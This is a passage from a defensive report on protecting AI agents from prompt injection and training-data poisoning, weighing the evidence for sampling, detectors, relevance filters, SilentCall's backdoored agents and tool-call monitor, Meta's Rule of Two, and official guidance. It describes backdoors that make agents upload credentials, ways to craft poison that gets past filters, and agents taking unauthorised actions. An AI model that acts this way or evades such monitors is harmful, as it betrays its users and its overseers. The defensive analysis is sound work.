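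Rules of this kind should have blocked the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's assistant. They would not have stopped chatbots from repeating the BBC journalist's invented ranking, because giving the user a false answer doesn't require a forbidden action. An adversary can still bias a summary, change a value that the rules allow an untrusted source to supply, or persuade an agent to choose one approved supplier over another. Voting could protect some of those choices if several independent sources discuss the suppliers. If the only source is the supplier's own page, the agent can limit how much it spends but can't use voting to check the page's claims.

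## Checking what agents read

Formal guarantees restrict what an agent can do, so most organisations will also rely on ordinary checks of the material it reads and the actions it takes. A reviewer who checks a small random sample will probably catch an attack that needs hundreds of documents, but will almost always miss one that needs a single email. Automated detectors can read everything, but in tests on long documents they missed many attacks or raised too many false alarms. Checking actions is often more practical because there is far less to review, but it can't catch a false answer.

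### The chance of finding a planted document

Suppose a reviewer checks a random fraction q of the documents in a collection, and recognises each hostile one they read with probability d. They find any particular hostile document with probability qd and miss it with probability 1 − qd. If the adversary planted m documents and these chances are independent, the reviewer finds at least one with probability

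1 − (1 − qd)^m

| Attack | Hostile documents | 1% checked, all recognised | 1% checked, half recognised | 10% checked, all recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hostile email | 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Zou and colleagues' false texts for one question | 5 | 5% | 2% | 41% |
| Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor | 250 | 92% | 71% | Over 99.9% |
| A backdoor that needs 1,000 examples | 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

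The size of the collection doesn't appear in the formula. If an adversary hides 250 documents in ten times as much clean text, a 1% check is just as likely to find one, but the reviewer has ten times as much to read.

It is optimistic to assume that a reviewer's chances of recognising each document are independent, since an adversary may write all the documents from one template. If the reviewer is equally likely to recognise all 250 documents or none of them, a 1% check succeeds 46% of the time, compared with 71% if the reviewer has a separate 50% chance of recognising each one.

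Checking even 1% of a training set is also a lot of work. At 1,000 tokens per document, the largest training set in Souly and colleagues' experiment would hold 260 million documents, and 1% of that is 2.6 million. Only software could check so many. If it wrongly flagged one clean document in 1,000, a person would have to look through about 2,600 false alarms to find two or three hostile documents. About 247 more would remain in the training set, so finding those few is mainly useful because the reviewer can then search the whole collection for the same phrase, author or website.

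### Making the adversary plant more

Software can also filter a whole collection. If a filter removes a fraction r of the hostile documents, an adversary who needs 250 of them to survive must plant 250/(1 − r). That means planting 2,500 documents if the filter removes 90% of them, 25,000 if it removes 99%, and 250,000 if it removes 99.9%.

The figure of 250 documents comes from one kind of backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. In Souly and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 90 fine-tuning examples were enough, so an adversary facing a filter that removes 99% of them would have to submit only 5,000 to 9,000. Hu and Hu's harmful command didn't take hold at all with 250 documents. A developer can't treat any of these numbers as a safe limit for a different model or behaviour.

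Filtering also makes random checks more effective if the reviewer samples the collection before the filter runs. If filtering forces an adversary to plant 25,000 documents instead of 250, the reviewer can check one document in 10,000 instead of one in 100 and still have a 92% chance of finding at least one planted document. Developers may therefore learn something from the documents their filters remove.

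A filter's removal rate applies only to the kind of document used to measure it. An adversary with a copy of the filter can test drafts against it and plant only those that pass, so the filter may remove almost nothing. Publishing a filter helps researchers check it but also makes this attack easier.

Filtering mistakes matter less in training data than in an agent's context. A developer who wrongly discards 1% of clean web pages loses little, because other pages contain similar information. An agent that wrongly discards one email may lose the only record of a flight time.

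For an attack that needs one document, a filter that stops 99% of attempts means that the adversary needs about 100 times as many. Each failed attempt may also alert someone. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that organisations log failed tool calls, since attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and that each failure has a 5% chance of alerting a defender who then blocks the attacker. The attacker succeeds before being blocked with probability

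0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05)

This is about 17%, however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. Without any monitoring, a persistent attacker would eventually succeed.

### Detectors in long documents

Liu and colleagues tested nine prompt injection detectors on the papers, résumés, code changes and emails in LongPIBench. The hostile versions contained the fake message from an authority. The ranges below are for the artificial documents in the four tasks.

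| Detector | Clean documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT classifier | 100% | 0% |
| Known-answer detection | 100% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| Prompt Guard | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 0% | 100% |
| Embedding-vector detector | 0% | 100% |

Four of the nine detectors gave the same verdict on every document, so they provided no information. Attention Tracker missed only 11% of attacks on average, but it flagged 43% of clean emails. If one email in 1,000 contained an injection, a user would see about 430 false alarms for each real attack.

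PIShield did better than the overall verdict on these detectors suggests. It flagged none of the 400 clean documents and caught 56% of the attacks. On real documents, it again flagged no clean ones and caught about half of the attacks. A detector that stops half of all attacks with almost no false alarms is worth running, but an attacker could get past it by sending a second email. Zero false alarms in 400 documents is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.7%, which would mean seven false alarms a day for an agent that reads 1,000 documents a day.

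All of these results are for a single attack, and detectors trained on familiar wordings may have been poorly suited to catching it. They could face the same problem in practice. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

One possible remedy is to split each document into segments, check them separately and flag the document if any segment looks hostile. The fake message takes up less than 2% of a 10,000-token paper but about a third of a 500-token segment, so it should be easier to notice. When Liu and colleagues tried this, most detectors missed fewer attacks with smaller segments but flagged many more clean documents. No detector balanced these two errors well at any segment size.

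The formula for random checks helps explain why. If a detector wrongly flags a clean segment with probability f, it flags a clean document of k segments with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. With f = 1%, a clean paper split into 20 segments has an 18% chance of a false alarm, and the same paper split into 100 segments has a 63% chance. To keep false alarms at 1% of clean papers, the detector could wrongly flag only one clean segment in 2,000 if papers have 20 segments, or one in 10,000 if they have 100. Segments of one paper resemble each other, so the detector's errors on them probably overlap, and the real increase should be somewhat smaller.

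### Keeping only what is relevant

A filter can also ignore the question of which text is hostile and keep only what the user's request needs. Phan and colleagues built MINE on this idea. It splits the retrieved text into short passages, represents each one as a vector, and looks for the set of passages with the highest value of

−½ log(1 − s²) − 0.4 × V

Here, s is the similarity between the user's question and the average of the selected passages, and V measures how far the passages spread around that average. The first term favours passages about the question, and the second removes passages that don't fit with the others. In short texts, selecting by relevance alone left the attack success rate at 12% on the smallest model tested, and adding the second term cut it to 0.5%.

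In long texts, none of five fixed attacks succeeded more than 3.3% of the time on any of three models. Phan and colleagues had more success with a pair of hostile passages they wrote to get past this filter. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the pair succeeded 5% of the time in short texts and 23% in long ones. The filter keeps 40 passages from a long text but only five from a short one, which may leave more room for hostile passages.

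This approach suits questions with short answers. Like other relevance checks, it would do little against Zou and colleagues' planted texts. It is also awkward for an agent that must read a whole contract, where a clause that seems irrelevant might matter.

Deleting suspicious text can stop an adversary from redirecting an agent but also make the agent less accurate. Phan and colleagues compared MINE with a trained detector that deletes whatever it flags. Attacks almost never succeeded against the detector, but when the attack imitated a conversation, the model answered only 4% to 26% of questions correctly. An adversary could exploit such a filter to suppress information by adding an obvious injection to the comments under a page they dislike.

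### Text that is harmless until something is added

A reviewer who examines one document or dataset alone can miss an attack that depends on other material. Clarke and colleagues' poisoned number lists seemed harmless until clean lists accompanied them, and an instruction split across several tool outputs may contain no suspicious part. Even a complete instruction can be ambiguous, since "send the report to this address" is an attack in one task and what the user wants in another.

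A developer could test training data by training a model on it, but a trial on a small sample may miss an attack. A random 1% of a training set would include only two or three of 250 planted documents, and Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor failed even with 100. Training only on a suspicious source would include all of its planted documents but leave out the clean data that might activate them. The most informative trial would use all of the suspicious material and a large sample of the data that will accompany it in the real run.

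Tests of the finished model can miss a backdoor for a similar reason, because they rarely include the trigger. The larger of the two poisoned agents in Pallakonda and colleagues' *SilentCall* experiments averaged within one percentage point of the original model across 18 standard benchmarks. Raising the randomness of the model's output was a better way to detect the backdoor. At a high setting, the poisoned agents ran the hidden command on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, while agents trained only on clean data never did. At a rate of 2%, about 150 requests give a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once. But the researchers knew what to look for, and a tester who doesn't would need another way to recognise a harmful command.

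### Records, trusted lists and separation

Controls on what agents read can rely on a document's source instead of judging its text. A source record notes where each document came from and who wrote it. Software can use the record to treat a web page differently from the user's own files. The record can't show that a document is hostile, but once someone finds an attack, they can use it to remove everything else from the same source, including notes that an agent saved to memory.

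A trusted list goes further and admits only approved sources. This can be very effective for an agent with a narrow job, such as reading a company's own price database. For a research agent that has to search the web, a list short enough to be safe may exclude most of what the user wants. Approved sources can also carry other people's text, such as comments on a news site or messages an attacker sends from a colleague's account.

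Developers can also mark untrusted text as something the model should not obey. In Phan and colleagues' tests, marking lowered the average attack success rate on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 70% to 57% in short texts and from 76% to 58% in long ones. It made almost no difference on that model against the attack that imitated a conversation. Keeping the text away from the model that chooses actions, as CaMeL does, is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model following a label.

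### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) combines a control on reading with controls on access and action. It lists three properties:

- The agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- The agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- The agent can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent may have at most two of these in one session without supervision. If it needs all three, a person must approve its actions, or the developer must provide another reliable check.

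A hostile email can make an email assistant forward private messages if the assistant reads mail from strangers, searches the user's inbox and sends mail. The developer can prevent this by admitting only mail from trusted senders, by removing access to private data, or by letting the assistant send a message only if the recipient is trusted or a person has read it first.

Meta applies the rule to other agents too. A travel assistant that searches the web and holds private details must ask before it books anything. A research assistant that sends requests across the web runs in a browser without the user's logins. A coding agent with access to company systems reads only material whose authorship the company can trace, and a person reviews cases where the filter may have blocked something legitimate. An agent can also change its configuration during a session. For example, it can browse the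 web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

The rule doesn't depend on the amount of hostile text, which fits the evidence that a single passage can redirect an agent. It also doesn't require anyone to recognise the passage as hostile. However, the rule's protection depends on what counts as a session, because hostile text can reach a later session through memory. A developer should therefore treat stored memory as an untrustworthy input unless its source is known.

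Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent less serious outcomes, such as misinformation in an agent's reply, and that a design can still fail if users approve warnings without reading them. The rule may also classify access too simply. An agent without access to private data can still do damage if it can post publicly or edit a shared document, so some agents with only two of the properties need further limits.

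### Checking each action before it runs

SilentCall's monitor inspects every tool call just before the agent carries it out. A classifier with 66 million parameters rates the call as safe, warning or critical in about four milliseconds. If the rating is critical, a larger language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested the monitor on 10,007 calls from the conversations they had used to train their agents. It caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. The classifier alone also caught every malicious call but wrongly flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. With GPT-5-nano as the judge instead, false alarms fell to 0.67%, but the average delay rose from about half a second to two seconds. A smaller judge let two malicious calls through, even though the classifier had rated both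 as critical.

The perfect detection rate is much less informative than it looks, because every malicious call was the same command in a different conversation. The command uploaded credentials to an outside location, which is suspicious in almost any context. The classifier had not seen this command in training, so it had learned something general, but the experiment can't show how often it would catch a subtler action, such as a payment to the wrong supplier.

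The false-positive rate is better supported, because the legitimate calls included thousands of different commands. If the errors are independent, a 1.73% rate gives an agent that makes 50 calls in a task about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm. The delay would probably be shorter in ordinary use. The reported rates imply that about a third of the test calls were malicious, and all of those went to the slower judge. With only legitimate calls, about 16% would go to the judge and the average delay would be about 0.2 seconds.

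An adversary might also try to mislead the judge. SilentCall's backdoor was in the agent's parameters, so the conversations contained no hostile instructions. In a prompt injection, however, the text that redirects the agent could also mislead a judge that reads the same conversation, much as Wu and colleagues' altered pictures could mislead a component that checked an agent's work. A judge that sees only the user's request and the proposed action would be harder to fool, but it would lack information that might explain why an unusual action was legitimate.

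### Official guidance

Recent guidance focuses mainly on limits outside the model. David C argues that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection, because a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers should therefore assume that an attacker can use any tool the agent can, and constrain the agent's actions with fixed rules. One simple rule lowers an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, so an agent reading a stranger's email can do only what the developer would let that stranger do.

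The NCSC published interim advice in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice recommends that organisations run higher-risk agents in sandboxes, block network connections by default and give each agent its own identity with short-lived credentials. Organisations should also monitor agents as they work and be able to stop them immediately. The NCSC is still preparing formal guidance. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published by the Australian government with international partners, recommends introducing agents gradually and limiting them to low-risk tasks.

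US guidance is less settled. In early 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, asked for comments on how to secure agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting. CAISI has since changed its name, and in October it joined two other agencies in issuing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). Its ten voluntary practices cover technical controls, monitoring, and protecting the monitors themselves. They concern agents that exceed their instructions without an adversary's involvement, but an organisation could use many of the same controls against redirection. In November, NIST released a draft update of the taxonomy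 by Vassilev and colleagues.

AI developers give similar advice. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there. The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on detection alone and favours limits on tools that no text in the context can override. It accepts classifiers as an additional layer, because fixed limits strict enough to be safe on their own may make an agent much less useful. This agreement is based on expert judgement and the known failures of detectors, and none of these documents reports an experiment comparing the recommended controls.

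### Where to spend oversight

Suppose an agent reads 1,000 documents and makes four payments a day, and a person can review 20 items a day. If they read 20 random documents, they have a 2% chance of seeing a particular hostile one. If they review all four payments, they see every attack that ends in a payment, whether it came from a web page, a poisoned memory or a backdoor in the model. They also only have to notice an unexpected recipient or amount, rather than recognise a cleverly worded instruction.

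That is a good argument for checking actions first when an agent can do something harmful or irreversible. The main drawback is interruption. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may click through approval requests without reading them, which gives only an illusion of oversight. Asking about four payments is likely to work better than asking about all 40 calls. Tighter permissions avoid the interruptions but prevent some legitimate work, and a monitor adds delay and false alarms.

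Checking an agent's actions doesn't catch harm in its answers, as with the chatbots that repeated an invented ranking. For agents that mainly give advice, someone has to check the evidence, for instance by tracing an important claim to its original source. This is slow, so it makes sense to do it only for claims that would change a decision.

Input checks are also more valuable for training data than for most things an agent reads. Removing poisoned documents once protects every later user, while removing a backdoor from a finished model may require guessing what the backdoor does. Developers have many chances to find an attack that needs hundreds of documents, although they must check enormous collections.

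Using both kinds of check can help a great deal if they fail for different reasons. If an input filter stops 90% of attacks and an action check stops 90% of the rest, 1% get through, but if the same attacks defeat both, 10% get through. Two language models that read the same hostile text are likely to miss some of the same attacks. A language model that screens documents and a fixed rule that limits payments to approved accounts should share far fewer failures.
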